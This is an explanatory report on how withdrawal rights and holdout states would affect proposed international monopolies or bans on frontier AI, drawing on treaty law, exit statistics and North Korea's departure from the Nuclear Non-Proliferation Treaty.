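# Withdrawal rights and holdout states under a global monopoly on frontier AI

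## What a global monopoly on frontier AI would be

Under a global monopoly on frontier AI, only one international body would be allowed to develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and everyone else, including companies and governments, would be forbidden to. "Frontier AI" covers both the best systems at a given time and the work of building their successors, so what the monopoly covers would change from year to year. No such monopoly exists. A small number of papers, most written since 2023, propose it to prevent a race between companies or countries from ending in AI that nobody controls, or in AI that lets one government or firm control everybody else.

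States usually join international organisations knowing that they can leave, but that right is hard to reconcile with a global monopoly on frontier AI. If members can leave and build their own frontier AI, the monopoly lasts only as long as every capable member wants it to. Preventing this would require members to give up more than states normally do under treaties. A state that never signed poses much the same problem as a member that leaves.

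### Training runs, chips and weights

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The weights are produced by a training run, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at each step to improve the model's outputs. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

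Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI, would need about eighty years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the speeds usual in training, and a thousand H100s would need about a month. By 2025, about thirty models had each used more than ten times that many operations in training, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop the development of much more powerful AI, gives that count in the *Summary* of its draft treaty.

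Governments could control frontier AI through the supply of chips. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) explain in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that algorithms and data vary from one system to the next, but every system needs computing power, which comes from physical hardware that inspectors can find. The chip supply is also more concentrated than the uranium supply ever was. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A few governments acting together could therefore decide who gets the means to train a frontier model.

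Control over chips becomes less effective over time, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for five years would end up allowing models with capabilities that would have required about 240 times as much compute at the start. Every proposal below therefore lets its governing body change the limit later, so a state that joins agrees to a rule whose future content it does not know. Control over chips can also prevent a training run, but once a model has been trained, a thief or a departing member needs only a copy of its weights and can run it on far fewer chips than training required.

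### Three proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the purest version of an AI monopoly in October 2023. They called it the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work people do, at any level of expertise. MAGIC would be a single, heavily guarded facility, and the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. A global moratorium would make all other training above that threshold illegal. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs, and would refuse chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply. MAGIC would go slowly, first trying to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones and stopping if it failed. Membership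 would be open to every nation, and members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether this is politically feasible.

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a more practical design called "Intelsat for AGI". It is modelled on Intelsat, the body that states set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every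 intellectual task. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, so the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or enforcing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have just enough, and no group could reach that threshold without the United States. Some of the checks on American power would be physical or technical. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and, if the engineering allows it, the weights would exist only as encrypted parts that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock. The arrangement would be interim, with a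 permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Its author calls the plan tentative and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

MIRI's draft of November 2025 proposes a ban rather than a joint project. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors training above 10²² FLOP, and restricts research that would make training more efficient. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, about half a million dollars' worth of hardware in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The smallest run that would need the Intelsat body's approval under the Forethought plan is a thousand times larger than the largest run MIRI's draft would ordinarily permit.

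Nobody would hold a monopoly under that ban, at least at first, though Scher and colleagues name a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting it. A ban has the same exit problem as a monopoly, because it too fails as soon as one capable state stops obeying. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Those are rough guesses from late 2025, but whatever the exact numbers, the limit has to bind everyone who could plausibly cross it.

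### The nuclear forerunner

The United States proposed a monopoly of this kind over atomic energy in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium and thorium mines to the plants that turn ore into bomb material, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the control system was working.

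Baruch added the condition that no veto could protect a state from punishment for breaking its atomic promises. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a decision, and the states most able to build a bomb in secret were great powers with vetoes or their friends. Penalties that these states could block would not deter them. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted the Americans to disarm first and did not want to submit its industry to an authority in which it expected to be outvoted. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

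The recent drafts are weaker on this point than Baruch's proposal. Enforcement under Intelsat for AGI needs a two-thirds vote that the United States can block. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council of the United States and China governs by unanimous decision, so either country could block a formal finding against itself, although other signatories could still act on credible evidence of their own. These vetoes are presumably meant to get the two countries to sign, but they make the rules hardest to enforce against the states most able to break them.

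### From AGI project to world government

A monopoly over one technology sounds narrower than a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the difference could disappear. The argument concerns the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it, and goes like this:

1. Suppose that developers can make an AGI reliably follow the instructions and values they give it. The project must then decide whom or what the AGI obeys. The obvious choice is a written constitution with the project's governing board as the final authority, including over changes to the constitution. The board then controls the AGI and, through it, the systems that come after.
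2. Suppose also that AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
3. Unless others check it fast, the project now has such a lead that it could dominate everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. At that moment the project decides what happens to the world. It might hand power back, for example by publishing the weights or giving them to political leaders, but that would be its own decision. It has become a world government in fact, whatever its founding documents call it.

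The argument depends mostly on the second step, and Forethought acknowledges how little anyone knows about it. The outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it continues, and how much the project can do without outsiders. The argument fails if bottlenecks slow progress and competitors catch up within months. It also fails, with worse consequences, if the first assumption is wrong and no board can control the AI.

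How easily others can check the project's power also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world because its own government can watch it and seize it. A single government is harder to stop, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments is the hardest for outsiders to check because it has more military power, may contain the entire chip supply chain, and leaves fewer strong adversaries. Although this weakens countries outside the project, Forethought prefers a consortium because its members can restrain one another, which makes a dictatorship less likely.

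Forethought's version of this argument is about a race, in which the leader must move fast enough that nobody catches up. A monopolist backed by an enforced ban can take its time, because the ban stops everyone else from advancing. But slowness alone does not keep a monopoly from turning into a government. MAGIC, with its deliberately cautious laboratory, might still reach the same dominance if the moratorium held for years and the facility succeeded in building powerful systems, though neither is assured.

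### Where things stand in late 2026

Governments are far from any of this. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the US and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other.

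Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had one line on AI, which said the countries should coordinate more and keep it under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to act autonomously in major military operations. Thorbecke (2026) called that the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation between the two powers in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump also warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

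None of these statements limits any training run. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty places secure channels between officials well before binding limits, so the incident channel could be an early step towards a treaty. It is equally possible that neither government wants to go further.

### Four positions and two kinds of exit

Any agreement of this sort would leave each state in one of four positions:

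- A member has joined and owes whatever the treaty demands.
- A former member joined and then left. It may take chips, trained engineers and knowledge of the project with it, which a state that stayed out from the start would lack.
- An outsider that accepts the limits never joined, but does not train forbidden models. Forethought's plan calls such a country "in good standing" and would give it a share of the profits.
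- A holdout never joined and does not accept the limits, whether or not it can yet build anything the treaty forbids.

The danger a state poses to the monopoly depends on more than its legal status. A holdout without chips is less of a threat than a dissatisfied member with a large data centre. Former members vary just as much, since a state might leave over money or voting rights and still observe every technical limit.

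Formal exit means ceasing to be a party to the treaty or a member of the organisation, while effective exit means being able, after leaving, to do what the treaty forbade. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a state to withdraw on twelve months' notice, but would let the other parties use that time to ensure that the state kept no capacity to build superintelligence. A state could therefore exit formally without exiting effectively.

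## The right to leave a treaty

A withdrawal right lets one party to a treaty end its own future obligations by giving notice, without anyone's consent, while the treaty continues for everybody else. Lawyers also call withdrawal "denunciation". The right usually appears in a short clause near the end of the text, and MIRI's draft has one.

Other ways out of an obligation have different legal effects. A state that breaches a treaty is still bound by it. Suspension pauses the obligations, which can resume later. Termination ends the treaty for all its parties, and expiry does the same on a date they chose at the start. A single clause can combine withdrawal and termination. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and their guns, any party could give two years' notice without a reason, but the notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December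 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this treaty as one of its precedents for an AI agreement.

For an AI monopoly, the difference between leaving a treaty and breaching it matters most. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains the consequences of each. A state that withdraws has to announce it, whereas states often breach treaties in secret. After a proper withdrawal, the treaty's tribunals and penalties no longer cover the state's later conduct, and the remaining parties cannot retaliate on the grounds of breach. They can still apply pressure from outside the treaty, such as trade sanctions. The departing state loses its vote and its seat on the treaty's inspection bodies. If it gets the procedure wrong, the withdrawal has no legal effect, and the state remains a party and is now in breach.

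A country that validly left an AI monopoly treaty and then started a giant training run would not violate the treaty. If the country had no right to leave, the same run would be a violation, and the other members could cite it when they cut off the country's chip supply.

### The default rules

The general law on leaving treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. With that consent, a member could leave even a treaty that forbade withdrawal.

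Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it. A state may withdraw only if it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer found that scholars still disagreed about which kinds of treaty imply such a right and what evidence would prove it. They also disagreed about whether the presumption was part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

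Article 62 lets a state withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That looks doubtful, because proposals for AI agreements include measures against this danger. A government that had signed a treaty with chip controls against outsiders could hardly argue that the parties had not foreseen a capable outsider.

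Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal frees a state from further obligations but leaves intact the rights and duties that arose before it left. The state would still owe unpaid contributions from its years as a member and be responsible for any illegal training run it carried out in that time. The article contains no general duty to return chips or stop using what the state's engineers learned, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to write such duties in.

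### Kinds of exit clause

Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving reasons, as long as it gives advance notice. Some also bar withdrawal during an initial period. According to Helfer, the notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs. The Paris Agreement on climate change follows this pattern. A party could give notice once the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after the notice. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

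Arms control treaties usually contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The departing state must name the events, but it alone judges whether they are extraordinary enough. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited defences against long-range missiles, had such a clause. The United States left in 2002, saying that the treaty stopped it from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea used a similar clause in 2003, Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

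In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström found neither government's explanation persuasive and saw no sign that having to explain had restrained either of them. He wrote soon after the withdrawals, when neither government had suffered for leaving, and he worried that this would make the next exit easier. Finke nevertheless recommends this kind of clause, with four months' notice, for an AI agreement if a capable state is likely to stay out of it.

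A few treaties block withdrawal in wartime. Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, requires six months' notice and a full explanation. If the state is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The Geneva Conventions and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons have similar rules. These rules exist because a government is most tempted to use a forbidden weapon, or to mistreat prisoners, once it is fighting.

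Five European states have left the Mine Ban Convention, all citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. All five were at peace, so they were not affected by the convention's rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is in an armed conflict. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. Instead, it told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

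So the ban on wartime withdrawal bound only the country with the most urgent reason to leave, and bound it only formally. The ban also rewards leaving early, since a state that waits until war breaks out has waited too long. An AI treaty that barred withdrawal during a crisis would have the same flaw, because a nervous member would do best to give notice at the first sign of trouble.

Some treaties have no exit clause, and a very few expressly forbid withdrawal. Helfer's example of a ban is the 1934 treaty under which the United States leases its naval base at Guantánamo Bay from Cuba. As long as the Americans stay, the lease continues until both governments agree to change it, so Cuba cannot end it alone. An AI monopoly that openly forbade its members to leave would have few precedents.

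### Treaties without an exit clause

The Charter of the United Nations has no exit clause, partly because Germany, Italy and Japan had all used their right to leave the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, in the years before the Second World War. However, the Charter's drafters recorded at the founding conference in 1945 that the organisation would not force a member to go on cooperating if that member felt exceptional circumstances required it to withdraw.

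Indonesia is the only UN member to have tried to leave. It announced its withdrawal in January 1965, after Malaysia, whose existence it opposed, took a seat on the Security Council. It came back in September 1966, by which time General Suharto had taken effective control. The UN did not make it reapply, and both sides agreed to treat the absence as a pause in cooperation. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies had done much the same at the World Health Organization in the 1950s, as had Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Helfer notes that returning states in such cases often paid part of the dues they had missed. After the UNESCO episode, the United States had the agency's constitution amended to allow withdrawal.

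North Korea tried to leave a treaty of another sort. In August 1997, after a UN human rights body criticised it, it gave notice of withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two main human rights treaties. The UN Secretary-General replied that this would take the consent of every other party. The covenant's monitoring body then gave its own answer in the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)*. Its argument has three parts:

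- The drafters left out an exit clause on purpose. The covenant lets a state withdraw its acceptance of one complaints procedure, and a protocol negotiated alongside it allows denunciation. So does the convention on racial discrimination, adopted a year earlier. People who wrote exit clauses into the neighbouring texts had not simply forgotten this one.
- The covenant is not the kind of treaty that implies a right to leave. It puts universal human rights into treaty form and has no temporary character.
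- The rights belong to the people living in the country. Once they have this protection, a change of government or the break-up of the state cannot take it away from them.

The Committee concluded that no party may leave. North Korea remained a party in the UN's records and later resumed reporting to the Committee.

Only some of this reasoning would carry over to an AI monopoly. The point about drafting carries over well, because nearly every modern arms control treaty has an exit clause, and a tribunal could fairly assume that negotiators who left one out of an AI treaty did so deliberately. The point about the nature of the treaty is less clear, since a departing state could argue that those same exit clauses show that treaties limiting dangerous technology normally allow withdrawal. The argument from individual rights fits worst, because limits on training runs are promises between governments,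 though somebody might claim that they protect all of humanity. Drafters who wanted to prevent withdrawal would therefore be safer prohibiting it explicitly than just omitting an exit clause.

In both cases the law settled the state's status, but nobody forced the state to do anything. Helfer doubts that barring withdrawal is a good way to get states to cooperate, because determined states leave anyway and usually return. Waiting for them to return works well enough for the UN, which lost little from Indonesia's twenty-month absence. Waiting would be riskier for an AI monopoly, because a member that left for twenty months might have a frontier model by the time it returned.

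### How often states leave

Exit clauses are common. Of the 264 international organisations in a dataset used in *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans), 146, or 55 per cent, had one in their founding treaty. Notice periods vary, but most of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) require more than four months. Finke calculates that four months would fall at the 28th percentile.

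Actual exits are rarer. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004 for multilateral treaties registered with the UN, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties, and states had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945. In some cases, a government was only dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a revised one. But Helfer left out treaties without exit clauses, so the count misses cases like Indonesia's, and the records do not cover threats to leave.

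In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas look at organisations instead of treaties. The paper summarises their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), for which they searched a century of news reports and found 488 exits from 534 organisations since 1914. That total includes suspensions by the organisation; 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide up to 2022. That rate has not risen in recent years. About half of the states that withdrew later returned, and governments carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

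One explanation is that states use withdrawal mostly to bargain. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates countries pay one another for delivering mail. The United States won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members', or when they are losing power and expect a worse deal later. A state that is gaining power has less reason to hurry. Most exits do not set off others, but a powerful state's departure can. Eight countries followed Britain out of the UN's industrial development agency between 2012 and 2017. Organisations usually survive withdrawals, though losing founding members makes their collapse more likely.

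Exit is rare, and states are no more likely to leave bodies with tough enforcement than weak ones, but these findings offer only limited reassurance about an AI monopoly. States may have agreed to tough enforcement only where they already liked the rules. And none of the 534 organisations kept its members from a technology that might let one of them dominate the rest. A state that threatens to leave the postal union wants cheaper post and intends to stay if it gets it, but a state might leave an AI monopoly to build the AI itself, and no concession short of letting it do so would bring it back.

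### Exit as insurance

Helfer argues that a right to leave a treaty can lead more states to join and to accept stricter obligations than they would if the promise were permanent. When a government signs, it does not know how the treaty will work out or what its successors will want, and an exit clause limits the damage if things go badly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) applies the idea to environmental treaties, which struggle to attract members because a country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's efforts. Earlier theorists had suggested that exit clauses would help, especially those with long notice periods.

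The insurance that a withdrawal right provides matters most to states that expect to be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues show why with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to a weak state under the founding rules, and leaving without a legal right would do it 4 units of harm through disruption and lost reputation. The powerful members can vote through changes that shift value from the weak state to themselves.

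If the weak state has neither a veto nor an exit right, the other members can take as much as 14 from it. That leaves it at minus 4, which is no worse than leaving illegally. If it can leave freely, they can take at most its gain of 10 before it leaves, so it never ends up worse off than if it hadn't joined. If it has a veto, it keeps the whole 10. A government that foresees this will ask for a veto or an exit right before it joins.

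The founding treaties fit the prediction. Exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of the organisations that decide unanimously, where every member has a veto. The share is 57 per cent under majority voting and 77 per cent where some members' votes count for more than others'. Daßler and colleagues do not claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause, since founders choose both together. Their later published study, described in The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, also found that vetoes and exit clauses tend to substitute for each other. The United States could outvote the smaller founders of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, so they would have good reason to ask for an exit clause.

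The model's result is different when a state can gain by leaving and doing what the others have promised not to do. If that gain is 12, a state with a free exit right leaves, since membership gives it only 10. Without that right, leaving reduces the gain by 4, to 8, so the state stays, and the model predicts that powerful founders will offer neither a veto nor an exit right. If the gain is 20, the state leaves either way, and the founders have no reason to set up an organisation that would not last.

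Frontier AI could be such a case. The first state to resume training while its rivals held back could gain an enormous lead, and if that lead is valuable enough, the wording of the exit clause will make no difference. But if the other members could reliably stop a departing state from training, as MIRI's draft intends, it would gain much less by leaving, and they could accept a right to withdraw. The model is crude, with two blocs of states that know each other's payoffs exactly, though this result needs few other assumptions.

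Exit clauses also weaken the commitment of members who intend to stay. Helfer points out that a state which fears its partners may leave has less reason to spend money on complying. Complying with an AI monopoly would be expensive. A country that closed its own laboratories and relied on the joint project would be badly placed if the country hosting most of the data centres then gave notice of withdrawal. It might keep a laboratory partly running as a precaution, and its partners would see that and do the same. The economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports this concern, in that the best initial agreement is shallower when partners may leave. But the exits in that model result from uncertainty about future domestic politics, which removing an exit clause would not eliminate.

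The harm an exit does also depends on whether the remaining members can deny the leaver the benefits. Members of a trade pact can raise tariffs again on a country that leaves, while nobody can exclude one country from a stable climate. An AI monopoly would provide both kinds of benefit. A state that left could lose its share of the profits and its access to the models, but it would still be safer for as long as everyone else kept holding back.

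## North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only country to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice before it took effect, and declared its withdrawal in January 2003. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. The founders of an AI monopoly would fear that a member might leave in order to build what the treaty forbids, and North Korea's exit is the closest precedent.

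The NPT allows five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep nuclear weapons and obliges them to pursue disarmament. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons but may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as generating power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that these countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs. These checks are called "safeguards".

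### The wording of Article X

The NPT's exit clause, Article X.1, is only three sentences long, but nearly every phrase in it matters to the dispute over North Korea:

- A party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The phrase presents leaving as something a sovereign state may do anyway, not as a favour from the other parties.
- It may do so "if it decides" that the conditions hold. The clause names no court or committee that has to agree.
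- The conditions are "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". A quarrel over fishing rights would not qualify.
- It must give all other parties three months' notice.
- It must also notify the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or force against a threat to peace.
- The notice must include a statement of the events that the departing state "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests".

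Most of this wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, describe its origin in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). In 1963 the Americans and British brought to Moscow a draft that listed specific grounds for leaving the test ban, such as a violation by another party or a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty. They had China in mind, because it was not going to sign, and American senators might have rejected a treaty that stopped the United States from responding to Chinese atmospheric tests, which began in 1964.

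Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, held that any country could leave a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests. He also opposed any wording that hinted at China. The phrase "extraordinary events" was vague enough for both sides. So the first supreme-interests clause was largely a way of dealing with a holdout, because it let members withdraw in order to respond if a state outside the treaty became dangerous.

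The NPT's drafters kept the 1963 withdrawal clause and added requirements to notify the Security Council and state reasons for leaving. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the arguments over the clause in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. The Soviet Union thought the treaty didn't need one, since states could always leave, and worried that including it might suggest they otherwise couldn't. The Americans insisted on a clause, again citing the Senate. West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever when the nuclear powers were not promising to disarm and NATO might dissolve. They got the exit clause and an initial term of 25 years, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995.

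Other governments tried to change the grounds for leaving, but the text stayed the same. Nigeria proposed that a state could withdraw if a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in their region. Canada objected that this would delay ratification, presumably because governments would wait to see who stayed out. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to count as a reason for withdrawal. Brazil wanted looser conditions and saw no role for the Security Council in a state's withdrawal from a treaty. The Soviet delegate replied in March 1968 that the Council was responsible for international peace and should hear the reasons from the departing state itself.

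Nielsen and Simpson observe that these negotiators were thinking about states that might leave because another state had broken the treaty or stayed outside it. They seem to have given little thought to a state that might itself break the treaty and then leave.

### From accession to the bomb

According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of further nuclear assistance. It delayed accepting the inspections the treaty required until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium, a potential bomb material, than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two further sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex.

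North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal. Its stated reasons were Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and a lack of impartiality among the inspectors. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in April. Bunn and Rhinelander recount in *NPT Withdrawal* that four of the five permanent members, and most of the other Council members, appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree. On 11 May the Council passed Resolution 825, which only called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply with its safeguards agreement. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

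The inspection dispute continued, and by mid-1994 the United States was preparing to bomb Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang that June and reported that the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production, let the IAEA verify this, and remain in the NPT. The United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and assurances that it would not attack with nuclear weapons. The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years.

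In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can be used instead of plutonium to make a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. It expelled the inspectors at the end of December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it owed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993. Its letter to the other parties complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. The letter also said that North Korea had "no intention of making nuclear weapons".

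The Security Council discussed the withdrawal behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before a new three-month notice would have run out. China and Russia opposed any action, the war in Iraq had split the Council, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter report that the United States put the withdrawal on the agenda but did not press for a decision. Afterwards the Council's president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern".

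North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the obligations of an NPT party. In effect, the Council used the UN Charter to apply the treaty to North Korea, whether or not it was still a party.

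North Korea ignored the order and had tested five more bombs by the end of 2017, despite a series of tougher sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads at the start of 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more.

### Did North Korea legally leave?

North Korea's claim that it needed to give only one more day's notice convinced few people. Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and restarting it ten years later. But if the 1993 notice had lapsed, the January 2003 announcement could count as a new one, taking effect three months later, on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter described this as the general view at the time.

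Bunn and Timerbaev accept that timing is no longer much of an issue, since far more than three months have passed. But they argue that because North Korea relied on its 1993 notice, the reasons in that notice must justify the exit, and that those reasons are inadequate. Team Spirit had taken place many times without prompting a withdrawal, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The complaint about biased inspectors was neither extraordinary nor, they argue, related to the spread of nuclear weapons. Calling it unrelated seems too strict, because inspection is central to the treaty. But it is hard to see how a request to look at two sites endangered the country's supreme interests, unless it was hiding something there.

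They conclude that the right to leave is limited. The drafters required a withdrawing state to give the Security Council its reasons so that the Council could test them. If a withdrawal might threaten the peace, the Council could delay it, attach conditions or forbid it.

*What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner 2012) makes the opposing case. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argues that the treaty's phrases "if it decides" and "it regards" leave every judgement to the departing state. The only limit he accepts is good faith, meaning that the state must sincerely hold the reasons it gives. In his view, other governments and the Security Council may criticise those reasons but cannot overrule them. He cites the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when no government, not even Russia's, disputed the legal validity of the American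 reasons. The United States itself conceded in 2007 that the NPT gave nobody the power to stop a withdrawal because the reasons for it were bad.

Joyner also thinks that mistakes in the notice do not cancel a withdrawal. He follows the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who compares Article X with the law of self-defence. The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but a state that fails to report does not lose its right to defend itself. On this view, a faulty notice is a breach for which a state might owe some reparation, but the state has still left. Helfer took the opposite view of treaties in general, that a withdrawal has no legal effect if the state does not follow the correct procedure. Asada's comparison works better for the statement of reasons than for the notice period, because the three months give everyone else a chance to respond. Asada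 does not need to apply it to the notice period in North Korea's case, since he dates the exit to 10 April.

Joyner has the better reading of Article X. The history gives Bunn and Timerbaev less support than they suggest. In March 1966, Egypt said that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power". Bunn and Timerbaev present Egypt as a supporter of the draft because of this statement, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not present their draft until more than a year later. Nielsen and Simpson treat the statement as a request for tighter limits, and the final text did not include those limits.

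As Bunn and Timerbaev argue, the UN Security Council can act against a state that leaves the NPT. But that power comes from the UN Charter, and the Council could give the same orders to a country that had never signed the treaty. The notice requirement ensures that the Council learns of a withdrawal in time to act, but gives it no new authority.

North Korea was also in breach of its safeguards agreement when it left. Article X does not limit the right to withdraw to states that are in compliance. In 2004 Germany proposed that the parties agree to deny violators this right, which suggests that the existing text does not. Under the Vienna Convention, North Korea remained responsible for its undeclared plutonium even if its exit was valid.

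The other parties have never settled whether they accept North Korea's withdrawal. Christopher Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department until January 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that for years the chair of NPT meetings kept North Korea's nameplate behind the desk. Neither displaying nor discarding it avoided implying a position on whether North Korea was still a party. Ford calls this a "dispiriting diplomatic charade".

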